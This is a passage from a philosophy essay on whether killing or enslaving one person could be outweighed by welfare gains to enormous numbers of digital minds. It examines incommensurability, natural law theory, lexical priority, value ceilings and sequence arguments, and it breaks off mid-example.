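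The argument can also rule out too much. If a similar prohibition covers detention, and freedom and health are always incommensurable, a city would be forbidden to hold one traveller for a day to stop an epidemic. As with persistent parity, a defender has to explain why killing and slavery are different from detention. The third premise also requires the incommensurability to be persistent.

### Choosing against a basic good

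The most developed attempt to connect incommensurability with absolute prohibitions comes from three Catholic philosophers, Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and John Finnis. They belong to the natural-law tradition, which bases morality on the goods that fulfil human nature. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, describe *basic goods* as reasons for acting that need no further reason behind them. Someone may enter a contest to win, and want to win for the sake of the prize money, but if we keep asking why, we eventually arrive at something like health or friendship. They list seven kinds:

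- life and health
- knowledge and the experience of beauty
- skilful work and play
- harmony with other people
- inner peace
- consistency between a person's conscience and conduct
- harmony with God or some other source of meaning beyond the human

Dignity is not on the list. Grisez and colleagues define it mainly as the worth of persons compared with everything below them, and say that human action cannot directly create or damage this worth. People protect someone's dignity by protecting the goods that fulfil her. If a woman's dignity suffers because she can't find the work she needs to support her family, others can restore it by helping her find suitable work. So on their view, an agent who kills the person in the test case is choosing to destroy a human life, not exchanging a quantity of dignity for welfare.

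They argue that basic goods of different kinds are incommensurable because a common measure would make them all the same kind of thing or reduce them to something more fundamental, and then they would not be separate basic goods. They add that the particular options people choose between are also incommensurable, even when the options serve the same good. A beach holiday and a mountain holiday, for example, each have some appeal that the other lacks.

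This second claim is more relevant, since the agent in the test case faces two particular options. It is also weaker than it sounds, because two options can each offer something the other lacks while one is still better overall. *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics* (Shea 2022) gives the example of a person with a sudden, life-threatening illness who could go to hospital or have dinner with a friend. Dinner has an appeal that the hospital lacks, but going to hospital is plainly better. Grisez and colleagues include committing adultery and remaining faithful among their incommensurable alternatives, yet they have no doubt which is right, so they clearly don't expect incommensurability to settle what a person may do.

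In their theory, incommensurability removes a justification for the trade. Grisez (1983), in *Christian Moral Principles*, criticises *proportionalism*, the view that doing harm can be right if it brings about a proportionately greater good. A proportionalist must be able to say which option is the lesser evil, and Grisez argues that this is impossible without some way of measuring the goods and harms involved. He also rejects rough estimates, because he thinks an estimate only makes sense where someone could in principle measure. But as Chang's examples showed, people can often rank things without a unit of measurement.

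Grisez also argues that proportionalism is incoherent. He holds that a moral judgement matters only when someone could choose the wrong option. If the agent knew that one option was definitely better, he thinks, she would have no reason to take the other and would stop considering it, so proportionalism would have no choice to guide. The obvious objection is that people often do what they know to be worse, perhaps out of fear. Grisez replies that people may be unable to act on a motive like fear unless they also find some rational ground for it, and that proportionalism is supposed to settle conflicts between rational grounds anyway. Shea's example is also a problem for this reply, because the sick person has a rational ground for going to dinner, since she values her friend's company, and she could choose dinner while knowing that she ought to be in hospital.

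Even if Grisez were right about measurement, that would not rule out the trade, because nobody could call either the trade or sparing the person the lesser evil. He therefore adds a separate norm, that people should not let a stronger desire for one instance of a good move them to destroy, damage or impede another. His examples include a military commander who tortures children to get information that will save many lives, and Caiaphas, the high priest in the Gospel of John, who argued that one man should die so that the nation would not perish.

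The theologian Richard McCormick accused Grisez of begging the question by using this norm against proportionalists, who reject it. Grisez answered that he first rejects proportionalism as incoherent, and only then derives the norm from a more general principle. This is a fair defence, and it confirms that Grisez uses incommensurability to defeat one argument for the trade and relies on the norm to forbid it.

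The two steps are not completely independent, however. Grisez says that an agent has the same kind of reason to respect the good she would destroy as to pursue the good she wants, so if she destroys one for the other, only the strength of her feelings can explain her choice. This plausibly describes some wrongdoing. But someone who refuses the trade also leaves one set of goods unrealised for the sake of another, and Grisez doesn't accuse him of giving in to his feelings. The difference is that he doesn't choose to destroy anything. Grisez's norm concerns what people choose to damage, and permits some harms that they foresee but don't choose. This distinction protects the victim, and it would be just as important if the goods were commensurable.

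Finnis once tried to connect the two steps more closely, in a 1980 argument that Mark Murphy sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics*. The argument is that destroying an instance of a basic good for no further purpose would treat it as worthless, which it isn't. Destroying it to bring about another good would make sense only if the other good were more valuable. But no instance of a basic good is more valuable than another, less valuable, or equally valuable, so it is always wrong to intend the destruction of one.

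This argument comes closer than any other in the tradition to deriving the prohibition from incommensurability, and it resembles the argument about the burden of justification. Its weak point is the claim that destroying one good for another makes sense only if the other is more valuable. A clarinettist who gives up music for the law makes a sensible choice, even though the law is not more valuable. Finnis could answer that attacking a good is different from declining to pursue it and needs a better excuse. That seems right, but the argument cannot rely on this principle because it was meant to support it.

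Finnis later adopted Grisez's approach, which derives particular norms from one general principle requiring people to choose only what is compatible with a will towards "integral human fulfilment", roughly the fulfilment of all people in all the basic goods. Grisez and colleagues explain wrongdoing as a failure to be completely reasonable. Suppose a library user throws away the waiting list for a novel and takes the book home. He gains a real benefit, so his action isn't pointless, but it is wrong because he lets his eagerness to read the book override his regard for the others waiting. On this account, an option may be wrong even if reasons support it and no better option defeats it, as anyone who wants to forbid the trade must hold. Murphy asks how we can know that the general principle is correct. Grisez defends it partly by saying that a first principle must leave room for whatever might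 contribute to a complete human community, but Murphy thinks this already assumes a great deal about what morality requires.

Other natural law theorists reject the claim about value. Shea distinguishes the "new" theory of Grisez, Boyle and Finnis from the classical one, whose defenders usually rank the basic goods. He argues only that the goods are sometimes comparable. In his example, learning whether people have free will is worth more than learning how many alien species appear in *Star Wars*. Grisez had replied to earlier critics that goods form hierarchies in several senses, but that none of these hierarchies gives proportionalists the common denominator they need.

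If Shea is right, a proportionalist could sometimes identify the better option, and incommensurability would no longer defeat every attempt to justify harm. But that isn't enough to justify the trade. Shea's comparisons concern what contributes most to a person's flourishing, other things being equal, and do not show that many people's gains outweigh one person's life. Someone could also agree with all of Shea's comparisons and still accept a norm against choosing to destroy a human life. The norm would then forbid some actions that made the world better. Grisez's theory seemed to avoid this problem by denying that anyone could make the comparison.

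Grisez says that killing animals for food does not violate his norm, because an animal's life is not an instance of a *human* good. The same might be true of a digital mind's life. The norm would then forbid killing one person for the sake of a trillion digital minds, but not forbid destroying a trillion digital minds for the sake of one person. Incommensurability can't account for that difference, because it applies equally in both directions. A natural law theorist would have to defend the difference by saying what is special about human beings, or extend the norm to every being capable of the same kinds of fulfilment.

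## Strict lexical priority and its weaker relatives

A lexical ranking puts dignity ahead of welfare, so it ranks the trade below sparing the person at every value of *n*. Anyone who uses incommensurability to defend dignity needs a further principle to forbid the trade, because incommensurability puts neither dignity nor welfare first.

### Comparing outcomes in pairs

Write each outcome as a pair of numbers, (dignity, welfare). Let the dignity number be minus the number of people who suffer a grave violation, and the welfare number be the good hours the digital minds gain. Then (*d*, *w*) is better than (*d*′, *w*′) if and only if

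*d* > *d*′, or *d* = *d*′ and *w* > *w*′.

In the test case, sparing the person is (0, 0) and the trade is (−1, *n*). Sparing the person is better because its first number is higher, however large *n* is.

Welfare still counts. If the killing is going to happen anyway, (−1, 2 billion) is better than (−1, 1 billion). Extra good hours always improve the trade, but no number of them makes it better than sparing the person. Both claims follow directly from a lexical order, but they were hard to combine using Chang's neighbourhoods of value.

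The ranking also allows people to add values up. Knutsson (2016) gives an example with two kinds of harm, one lexically worse than the other. Two serious harms and four minor ones make (−2, −4), which is worse than one serious harm and five minor ones, (−1, −5). Together the two scenarios come to (−3, −9). (Knutsson doubts that anyone can really sum values across individuals, but the doubt has nothing to do with lexical priority.)

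A lexical order is complete and transitive, so it avoids the harmful cycle that incommensurability allowed, in which an agent enslaved two people and then released one. It ranks the original state highest, the state after the release next and the state with two slaves lowest. On this ranking, the agent should never have enslaved anyone, and releasing one person was an improvement even though the minds lost billions of good hours.

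A ranking of outcomes doesn't forbid anything by itself. If an agent must always choose the better option, the trade is wrong at every *n*. Someone who thinks people may sometimes do less than the best, as when they keep both kidneys, has to add that killing to benefit others is not one of those cases. The ranking also favours committing one killing to prevent two, since −1 is greater than −2, and many defenders of dignity reject that.

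### Why a single scale cannot represent the order

The economist Gérard Debreu showed that if dignity and welfare both vary continuously, strict lexical priority makes it impossible to give each pair a single number so that better outcomes always have higher numbers. The short proof below follows Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*.

Suppose some function *u* gives every pair a real number in the right order. For any level of dignity *a*, (*a*, 2) is better than (*a*, 1), so *u*(*a*, 2) is higher than *u*(*a*, 1), which leaves an interval between them. For any higher level *b*, even (*b*, 1) is better than (*a*, 2), so the interval for *b* lies entirely above the interval for *a*. No two intervals overlap, and each contains a fraction, so every level of dignity would have a fraction to itself. But the levels of dignity are real numbers, which can't all be arranged in a numbered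 list, while the fractions can. There are therefore more levels of dignity than fractions, so *u* can't exist.

The proof uses only two levels of welfare, which means that the trouble comes from letting dignity vary continuously. If dignity is a whole number of violations, a single scale is possible. For instance, an outcome with *v* violations and *n* good hours could have the score

−*v* + *n*/(*n* + 1).

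One violation with nine good hours then scores −0.1, and one violation with 999 good hours scores −0.001. The score never reaches zero, which is the score for sparing the person. These numbers only rank the outcomes, and the gaps between them have no meaning.

Even in the continuous case, numbers can represent the order if they include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows that if ε is a positive infinitesimal, the formula

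*d* + ε*w*

puts every pair in the right place. The trade scores −1 + ε*n*, and since ε*n* is still infinitesimal for any finite *n*, the total stays below zero. Debreu's result is therefore no objection to putting dignity first. It shows only that people who do so can't express their whole ranking in ordinary numbers if dignity comes in continuous degrees.

More fundamentally, lexical priority requires rejecting the Archimedean assumption that enough of a lesser good can outweigh any amount of a greater one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, illustrate the assumption with holidays. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen would probably prefer Copenhagen if the trip there were long enough. Most goods seem to work like this, so a defender of dignity's priority has to explain why dignity is an exception.

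### Trumping, discontinuity and superiority

Under what Griffin called *trumping*, any amount of the higher value is worth more than any amount of the lower. Under his weaker *discontinuity*, a large enough amount of the higher value is worth more than any amount of the lower, but a smaller amount may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both differ from Raz's kind of incommensurability because they clearly rank one value above the other.

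Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the corresponding relations *strong superiority* and *weak superiority*. If protecting one person from being killed is strongly superior to a good hour, it is better than any number of good hours. If it is only weakly superior, protecting some number of people, perhaps a thousand, is better than any number of good hours, but enough good hours may still outweigh protecting the one person in the test case.

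Griffin also described a version of discontinuity in which, once people have enough of the lower value, any amount of the higher value outranks any further amount of the lower. In the test case, this would protect the victim if the digital minds were already comfortable, but might not if they were badly off.

Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, proves that if values add up, a good that is weakly superior to another must also be strongly superior to it. Weak superiority is therefore unstable as a moderate compromise. Suppose that protecting one person is no better than a million good hours. If values add up, protecting two people is no better than two million hours, and protecting a thousand is no better than a billion. However many people are protected, protecting them is no better than some number of good hours, so weak superiority fails.

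Anyone who accepts weak superiority but rejects strong superiority has to deny that values add up. Jensen shows that the total value of the lower good must then have an upper limit. This makes weak superiority much less impressive than it sounds. Say one good is worth one unit every time, while another is worth three units the first time, with each further instance worth half the one before. The total for the second good never reaches six, so six instances of the first good are better than any number of instances of the second. The first good is therefore weakly superior, even though a single instance of it is worth less than the first instance of the second.

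Griffin thought that fifty years of life with deep relationships, beauty and accomplishment could outrank any number of years barely worth living, and he denied that the later of these years would be worth less than the earlier ones. He called this "the suspension of addition". Jensen's proof suggests that no such middle position exists, because either the lesser years can add up to more than the better life, or their total value has a limit.

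Griffin's example also concerns kinds of welfare within one life. Franz Brentano, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross made similar claims about higher and lower goods, and Ross thought that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Such views may not protect a human being from digital minds that can have the higher goods too. If the *n* minds each gained a deep friendship or an understanding of the universe, ranking friendship above simple pleasure would give no reason to refuse the trade. To rule out the trade, the priority has to attach to the victim's dignity rather than to the quality of anyone's life.

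A closer model is the claim that some bads outweigh any amount of good. Knutsson reports that Jamie Mayerfeld held this about torture, on the ground that no number of people in lifelong bliss could make up for one person's lifelong torment. Mayerfeld's claim concerns suffering, so it wouldn't cover a painless killing, but a defender of dignity could make the same claim about killing and enslavement.

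### Rawls and the priority of liberty

The most influential lexical order in political philosophy comes from *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999). Rawls ranks a principle of equal basic liberties above the principle that governs social and economic inequalities, and requires a society to satisfy the first before it turns to the second. So a government may not make everyone richer by taking away some citizens' freedom. The book opens with the idea behind this ranking, that each person has an inviolability which even the welfare of a whole society cannot override. Rawls denies that a greater good for others can make it right for some people to lose their freedom, which is very close to refusing to enslave one person for the sake of *n* digital minds.

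Rawls admitted that the idea of a lexical order seems to offend "our sense of moderation and good judgment", and concluded that in general such an order "cannot be strictly correct". He thought it might still be an illuminating approximation under "certain special though significant conditions".

If strict priority is an approximation that gives the right answers only because the gains in ordinary politics are modest, there is no reason to trust it when *n* is a trillion. Someone who wants to reject the trade at every *n* has to claim more for lexical priority than Rawls did, at least for killing and enslavement.

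### Infinite value

An apparently simpler option keeps one scale and counts a grave violation as infinitely bad. The trade then has a value of −∞ + *n*, which is still −∞, so no finite *n* makes it an improvement.

Unfortunately, −∞ also swallows differences that matter. Two killings come to −∞ as well, so they are no worse than one. If someone has already been killed, giving the minds a trillion good hours does not improve the world, because its value stays at −∞. A lexical order keeps both distinctions, since it compares numbers of violations and uses welfare to break ties. (Infinite value causes more trouble when outcomes are uncertain, because any chance of an infinite loss, however small, is itself infinitely bad.)

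Some philosophers have thought that a superior good must be infinitely valuable. Jonathan Riley argued that if a higher pleasure had only finite value, some number of lower pleasures would match it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, reply that this follows only if values are additive. If the total value of lower pleasures stays below a finite limit however many there are, a higher pleasure can exceed that limit and still have finite value.

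### One scale with a ceiling

A ceiling on the total value of welfare can protect the victim without pairs, infinities or infinitesimals. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives an example in which one mild headache counts as −1, two count as −1½, three as −1¾, and so on, while a death counts as −2. The total for *n* headaches is

−(2 − 2^(1−*n*)),

which gets closer and closer to −2 but never reaches it. A death is therefore worse than any number of headaches, although every number involved is finite and each extra headache makes things slightly worse.

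Good hours can follow the same halving pattern. The table compares scoring with this ceiling to the other ways of scoring an outcome. In the third column, ε is the infinitesimal value of one good hour.

| Outcome | Lexical pair | With infinitesimals | Infinite value | Ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody killed, no gain | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One killed, one good hour | (−1, 1) | −1 + ε | −∞ | −1 |
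| One killed, three good hours | (−1, 3) | −1 + 3ε | −∞ | −¼ |
| Two killed, three good hours | (−2, 3) | −2 + 3ε | −∞ | −2¼ |

With a ceiling of exactly 2, the protection is weak. After three good hours the trade is only a quarter of a unit worse than sparing the person, and after twenty it is worse by about two millionths. Any unrelated benefit of the killing, such as saving a painting, could then make the trade the better option. Setting the disvalue of a killing well above the ceiling would solve this, as long as the gap also allowed for minds that start out badly off. If misery can lower the total by nearly 2 and happiness can raise it by nearly 2, lifting enough minds from misery to happiness is worth almost 4, so a killing has to count for at least that much.

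The main drawback is again that later beneficiaries count for almost nothing. Smith objects that a ceiling places different value on different people's well-being. If the minds all have their hours at once, nobody comes first or last, and one might prefer to divide the total equally. Each mind's hour would then lose value whenever another mind has one, and with a million minds, each hour would count for about two millionths of a unit.

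A gentler curve helps for a while. Suppose that the value of *n* good hours is

2*n*/(*n* + *k*),

where *k* is a billion. The total still never reaches 2, but the value of each extra hour falls much more slowly. After nine billion good hours, the next one is worth a hundredth of what the first was worth. After 999 billion, it is worth a millionth. No curve avoids the problem altogether, because if each extra hour kept even a tiny fixed value, enough of them would break through any ceiling.

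This is hard to reconcile with equal treatment of digital minds. If a trillion of them already had good lives, relieving the trillion-and-first from pain would hardly matter. The ceiling could also disadvantage humans. If human and digital welfare share one total, a child's recovery from an illness would add almost nothing to that total in a world full of happy digital minds. Humans could have a separate total, but then equally good hours would count differently depending on what kind of being had them.

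### Separate totals for humans and digital minds

Hong defended a view of roughly this kind in 2024, in an attempt to protect humans from super-beneficiaries without appealing to any value except welfare. On Hong's *group prioritarianism*, a group's welfare contributes less and less to the overall good as the group becomes better off. In the simplest case there are two groups, with total welfare *H* for humans and *S* for super-beneficiaries, and the overall good is

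*g*(*H*) + *g*(*S*),

where *g* is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root.

Hong's main concern was how to share resources. If super-beneficiaries are a thousand times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare, they should get all the resources under ordinary utilitarianism. With a square root for *g*, humans get about 0.1 per cent. With a logarithm, which flattens faster, each group gets half. Either way, some humans should remain, and replacing the last humans with super-beneficiaries makes the world worse.

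However, protecting humanity does not guarantee protection for each person. A square root and a logarithm both rise without limit, so with a large enough *n*, the digital minds' gain still outweighs the loss of one human life. Suppose the two groups have the same total welfare. Killing one human then makes the world better if the minds gain slightly more welfare than the victim loses. If the minds' total is ten thousand times the humans', the gain must be about a hundred times the loss with a square root, or about ten thousand times with a logarithm.

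The logarithm gives humanity as a whole a kind of absolute protection, since its value falls without limit as the human total approaches zero. Killing one person out of eight billion leaves the total far from zero, so individuals don't get the same protection. A defender of individual dignity could use a function with a ceiling instead, but would then face the problems of ceilings again.

Group prioritarianism has its own difficulty with equal treatment, because it weights a benefit by the welfare of the recipient's group. A miserable digital mind would have a weak claim to help if most other digital minds were flourishing. Hong accepts that a small benefit to a well-off member of a disadvantaged group can sometimes matter more than a large benefit to someone worse off. The view also depends on how one divides individuals into groups, and its protection for humans disappears if everyone belongs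 to a single group.

### Does welfare ever get to decide?

A lexical order avoids these problems of unequal weight, since every good hour counts for the same amount in the second number. But the second number may hardly ever matter. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a ward design with slightly thicker curtains and one that would let doctors relieve thousands of patients' pain a day sooner. Privacy is plausibly a matter of dignity, so on a strict lexical view the hospital should choose the curtains. Almost every choice affects somebody's dignity a little, for example through an intrusive question on a form or a rude clerk. If dignity comes in fine degrees, two options will almost never tie on dignity, so welfare will almost never decide between them.

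Rawls saw this danger and noted that later principles "will never come into play" unless the earlier ones have a limited application and make definite demands that a society can meet. He thought equal liberty could come first because a society can secure it. If the principle of utility came first, later principles would never apply, because there is always more welfare to produce.

A defender of dignity can meet Rawls's condition by giving priority only to violations above some threshold of gravity. The pair then becomes (grave violations, everything else), and minor indignities go into the second number, where they trade off against welfare. Neither ward design involves a killing or enslavement, so the designs tie on grave violations and the hospital can weigh privacy against pain. Likewise, the clerk may call a man by his queue number if doing so gives a trillion minds a good hour. Counting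 grave violations in whole numbers also removes the obstacle that Debreu found.

Knutsson describes a similar threshold that Justin Klocksiem proposed for pain. Klocksiem separates mere discomfort, such as an itchy mosquito bite, from genuine pain, such as a broken bone, and holds that a long enough episode of genuine pain is worse than any amount of discomfort. He thinks the line reflects a real difference in how the experiences feel. A threshold for dignity needs a comparable basis, and one candidate is whether someone still has control of his own body and life. A day's detention to stop an epidemic presumably falls below the threshold and a lifetime of slavery above it, so somewhere between them a slightly longer or harsher confinement would have to cross it. Critics have built step-by-step arguments on this point.

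The threshold does not solve another part of the idleness problem. Murder is a grave violation wherever one draws the line, and a government can nearly always prevent a few more murders by hiring more police. If the first number counts every murder in the country, the government should spend its whole budget on preventing murder before it builds a library or a swimming pool. Rawls's condition fails again, because nobody can finish preventing murder. An agent can usually fully meet a demand to commit no grave violations, but that demand gives priority to the agent's own conduct and no longer to minimizing the number of violations in the world.

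## Step-by-step arguments against lexical priority

Suppose that slavery counts as a grave violation only if it lasts at least a thousand days. On a lexical view, enslaving one person for a thousand days is then worse than enslaving a trillion people for 999 days each. That is hard to believe, and any other threshold has a similar implication. *Sequence arguments*, also called spectrum or continuum arguments, use this difficulty to object to lexical priority itself.

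### From killing to a passing slight

Imagine a list of wrongs that starts with killing and ends with a passing slight, such as a clerk calling a man by his queue number. Lifelong slavery comes near the top, followed by shorter periods of slavery, then imprisonment, a day's detention, a humiliating search and a public insult. Each wrong is only a little less grave than the one before, and each has a different victim. The argument has three premises:

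1. For each wrong on the list, some number of instances of the next wrong would be worse than one instance of it.
2. Replacing part of a collection of wrongs with something worse makes the whole collection worse.
3. "Worse than" is transitive.

Suppose the list has twenty steps, and ten instances of a wrong are always worse than one instance of the wrong just above it. Ten instances of the second wrong are then worse than one killing. Replacing each of those ten with ten instances of the third wrong gives a hundred instances of the third, which are worse still. After twenty steps, 10²⁰ slights are worse than one killing.

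The argument introduces welfare at the bottom of the list, with slights. Most people would probably accept one slight for a trillion good hours. If so, 10²⁰ slights together with 10³² good hours seem better than neither. One killing is less bad than those slights, so one killing together with the same good hours is better still. This is the trade in the test case, with *n* = 10³².

The argument relies on the concession that made lexical priority workable, that minor indignities can be traded off against welfare. A defender who withdrew this concession would again have to put thicker ward curtains ahead of relieving patients' pain.

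### What small steps can add up to

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved two results about lists of this kind. They wrote about goods, but the results also hold for bads, as Vinding explains for suffering in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020). For wrongs, strong superiority means that one killing is worse than any number of slights, and weak superiority means that some number of killings is worse than any number of slights.

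One result is that strong superiority can hold between the two ends of a list without holding between any neighbours. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three items worth 5, 3 and 2, in which each further item of the same type contributes half as much as the one before. The table treats these numbers as the badness of killings, beatings and insults. (The gaps are unrealistically large, but a longer list could have smaller ones.)

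| Wrong | One | Two | Three | Limit, however many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Beating | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Insult | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Three beatings are worse than one killing, and three insults are worse than one beating. Yet no number of insults is as bad as one killing, because their total badness never reaches 4.

The chain fails at the second premise, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call *Independence*. Under Independence, replacing each of the three beatings with three insults should make things worse, but the nine insults have a total badness of just under 4, compared with 5.25 for the three beatings. If Independence holds and the ranking is complete and transitive, strong superiority between the ends requires strong superiority between some pair of neighbours. The proof multiplies the numbers needed at each step, as the argument about slights did.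 If no neighbouring pair had strong superiority, the product would be a number of slights at least as bad as one killing.

Strict lexical priority can't escape the argument this way, because it adds up each value separately and so satisfies Independence. A defender who gives up Independence in effect accepts a ceiling on the total badness of lesser wrongs, so additional victims count for almost nothing once the total is near that ceiling.

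Weak superiority, by contrast, must hold between some pair of neighbours on a list if it holds between the ends, even without Independence. Suppose that a thousand killings are worse than any number of insults. Either they are also worse than any number of beatings, in which case there is a break between killings and beatings, or some number of beatings is at least as bad as the thousand killings. By transitivity, that number of beatings is worse than any number of insults, so the break comes between beatings and insults. On a longer list, repeating this reasoning narrows the list to two neighbours. In the table, both steps have a weak break, since two killings are worse than any number of beatings, and two beatings are worse than any number of insults.

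The proof assumes a complete ranking. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that without completeness a milder break remains, in which there is some number of instances of one wrong such that no number of instances of the next is worse.

They disagree about what to conclude. One option is to deny that small worsenings can ever lead to something radically worse, which casts doubt on whether any good is superior to another. Alternatively, weak superiority may be less drastic than it sounds, so that one thing can be weakly superior to another while being only slightly better. The table gives some support to this second reading, because its weak breaks result only from shrinking contributions. But this doesn't much help someone who thinks that each additional victim matters as much as the last.

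Vinding looks for realistic cases in which the strong break disappears. For example, some number of seconds of torture might be worse than any number of stubbed toes, even though a single second isn't. A defender of dignity could similarly claim that a thousand days of slavery are worse than any number of slights, although one day is not. The list would run from a slight to one day of slavery, then two days, and so on to a thousand. Enslaving two people for 999 days each is worse than enslaving one person for a thousand, so no step between periods of slavery has a strong break.

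Vinding notes that such a view can add up suffering across people or only within one life. Both versions have awkward implications for slavery. If days in different lives count together, enslaving a thousand people for a day each is worse than any number of slights. If the thousand days must fall within one life, the strong break returns. Enough slights could then be worse than any given number of 999-day enslavements, but no number of slights could be worse than a single thousand-day enslavement. By transitivity, no number of the shorter enslavements could be as bad as the longer one.

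### A series that never reaches the bottom

The list of wrongs has a fixed number of steps, but some sequence arguments rely on a weaker premise. For confinement, the premise would be that for any number of people imprisoned for any length of time, there is some larger number whose slightly shorter imprisonment would be worse. Someone who applies this premise repeatedly gets an endless series of ever shorter confinements, and may assume that the series eventually reaches a single day.

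Broome calls this assumption the *Continuum Fallacy*. The confinements might last ten years, then nine, then eight and a half, then eight and a quarter, and so on, always getting shorter but never falling below eight years. Broome finds the fallacy in Parfit's Continuum Argument, in Larry Temkin's 1996 series from torture to a hangnail, and in Dale Dorsey's 2009 series from the loss of a life to a headache. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve had already spotted it in Temkin's series.

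A simple formula shows that the weak premise can be true and the conclusion false. Let the badness of confining *n* people for *t* days each be

*t*(2 − 1/*n*).

This ranking is complete and has no vague boundaries. One person confined for ten years, or 3,650 days, scores 3,650. A group confined for five years scores less than 3,650 no matter how large it is, so the single ten-year confinement is worse. Yet for every group there is a larger group whose shorter confinement would be worse, as the weak premise requires. The ranking also has no special threshold at five years, since eight years for one person is worse than four years for any number of people.

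A strict lexical order can also satisfy the weak premise, as long as there is no shortest grave confinement. If every confinement of more than five years is grave, then for each grave confinement there is a slightly shorter one that is also grave, and two of the shorter confinements are worse than one of the longer.

Broome points out that a series that approaches a limit also avoids the discontinuity of a true lexical order, in which a tiny change can move an outcome past a great many others in the ranking. He thinks this discontinuity is why Rawls said that such an order could not be strictly correct. A ranking like the one in the formula changes smoothly and still implies that no number of short confinements is worse than one long one.

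Critics can make the argument valid by strengthening its premise to claim that a *finite* series of reductions leads from the top of the scale to the bottom, and that a large enough increase in numbers more than makes up for each reduction. Broome rejects this premise, which he calls *Sequential Substitution* in the case of populations. Given transitivity, the premise is equivalent to the conclusion, because a direct comparison between top and bottom is a finite series with one step, so critics shouldn't expect anyone who rejects the conclusion to grant the premise.

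Broome argues that the premise appeals to people because they confuse the order of two phrases. It may be true that for every group there is some reduction that greater numbers can make up for. It doesn't follow that there is a single reduction that greater numbers can make up for in every group. Broome compares this to a version of Zeno's paradox. An arrow in flight always has some small distance left to cover, but if that distance were always the same, the arrow would never reach the target.

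Broome also warns against trusting intuitions that favour the premise, because many people think adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad and would reject even the weaker premise about populations. This warning doesn't apply to dignity, since hardly anyone thinks that wronging additional people is neutral.

His diagnosis seems right about the endless series, but it is less persuasive once the steps have a fixed size. With steps of one day, the formula implies that confining 2,000 people for 3,650 days each is worse than confining any number of people for 3,649 days each, because the 2,000 score about 7,298.2 and no number of people confined for a day less can reach 7,298. Someone can find this incredible without confusing the order of two phrases. Because the finite premise and the conclusion are equivalent, confidence in every step can support the conclusion, just as doubt about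 the conclusion counts against at least one step.

### A similar dilemma for the other side

Critics of lexical priority usually recommend an Archimedean ranking instead. Thornley argues in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that such rankings have a similar problem. Thornley assumes that the ranking is transitive, that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to how its outcomes compare, and that a finite number of slight steps can lead from any life to any other.

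If a lexical view ranks populations completely, it implies that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives. Otherwise, its ranking must be radically incomplete, so that many populations remain incommensurable even after very large changes in size.

Archimedeans deny that there are such breaks among good lives. But they believe that no number of good lives is worse than any number of bad lives, and a series of slight steps can also lead from good lives to bad ones. So if their ranking is complete, they too must say that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives. If it is incomplete, then for any wonderful population and any terrible one, there is a third population that is not worse than the wonderful one and not better than the terrible one. Thornley concludes that the lexical dilemma gives little reason to prefer an Archimedean view.

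The list of wrongs could likewise continue past the slight to a remark that is almost a slight but wrongs nobody. One slight is a worse wrong than any number of such remarks. So anyone who believes that there are wrongs accepts that a tiny difference between two acts can sometimes matter more than any difference in how many of each there are.

The comparison gives defenders of dignity only limited help. The break between a slight and a harmless remark is easy to explain, because only the slight is a wrong. But slavery for a thousand days and slavery for 999 are both terrible wrongs, so a break between them needs some other explanation.

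### When the steps are only partly true

A long argument can also fail because each of its steps is slightly less than fully true. Classical logic rules this out because it treats every statement as either true or false. In *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, Knutsson (2021) used logics with degrees of truth from 0 to 1. For example, if Bob is bald to degree 0.3, "Bob is bald" might be true to degree 0.3.

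Transitivity then comes in several versions. Suppose that an argument has twenty steps, each true to degree 0.95:

| Version of transitivity | Guaranteed truth of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| The conclusion is at least as true as the least true step | 0.95 |
| The degrees of truth multiply | About 0.36 |
| The shortfalls from full truth add up | 0 |

Knutsson examined ten versions and proved results about the claim that enough of the worst item on a list is worse than any number of the mildest. On the strictest versions, including the one in the table's first row, the same claim about some pair of neighbours is at least as true as the original. When the degrees of truth multiply, the sequence argument still works if the original claim is completely true, but a defender can avoid it by holding that the claim is true only to some high degree. When the shortfalls from complete truth add up,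 the argument is generally invalid even if the original claim is completely true.

In one of Knutsson's examples, the claim about the two ends of a list is true to degree 0.7, while the corresponding claims about neighbouring items are true only to degree 0.5. Knutsson tentatively thinks that most of the versions that make sequence arguments valid are implausible, and concludes that the path to a convincing argument of this kind "looks narrow".

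This helps lexical views more than it helps the person in the test case. Knutsson leaves open what it means for a value claim to be true to degree 0.7. An agent who must decide whether to kill someone needs to know how to act on such a claim, and a defender who accepts degrees of truth no longer says without qualification that killing is worse than any number of slights. The version in which shortfalls add up doesn't require that qualification, but its defenders would have to show that it is the right account of "at least as bad as".

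### Where the chain could break

A defender of strict lexical priority can reject one of the steps. She might say that although the steps look equally small, one of them takes away a person's control over his own life, and that this is a large loss even if the step takes only one more day. Broome reports that Teruji Thomas prefers a similar response in population ethics, denying that a finite number of truly slight steps leads all the way down.

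A critic can insert other wrongs just below killing, even though killing may seem a natural place for the break because a person is either dead or alive. An attacker might put someone into a permanent coma, or into a coma that lasts until one minute before his natural death. It is hard to believe that killing one person is worse than putting a trillion people into such comas.

Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, explains why breaks of this kind are so puzzling. Suppose that the threshold is a thousand days of slavery, and compare three outcomes:

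- **A:** One person spends a thousand days in slavery.
- **B:** The same person spends a thousand days in slavery, and a trillion others spend 999 days in slavery.
- **C:** The same as B, except that the first person goes free one day earlier.

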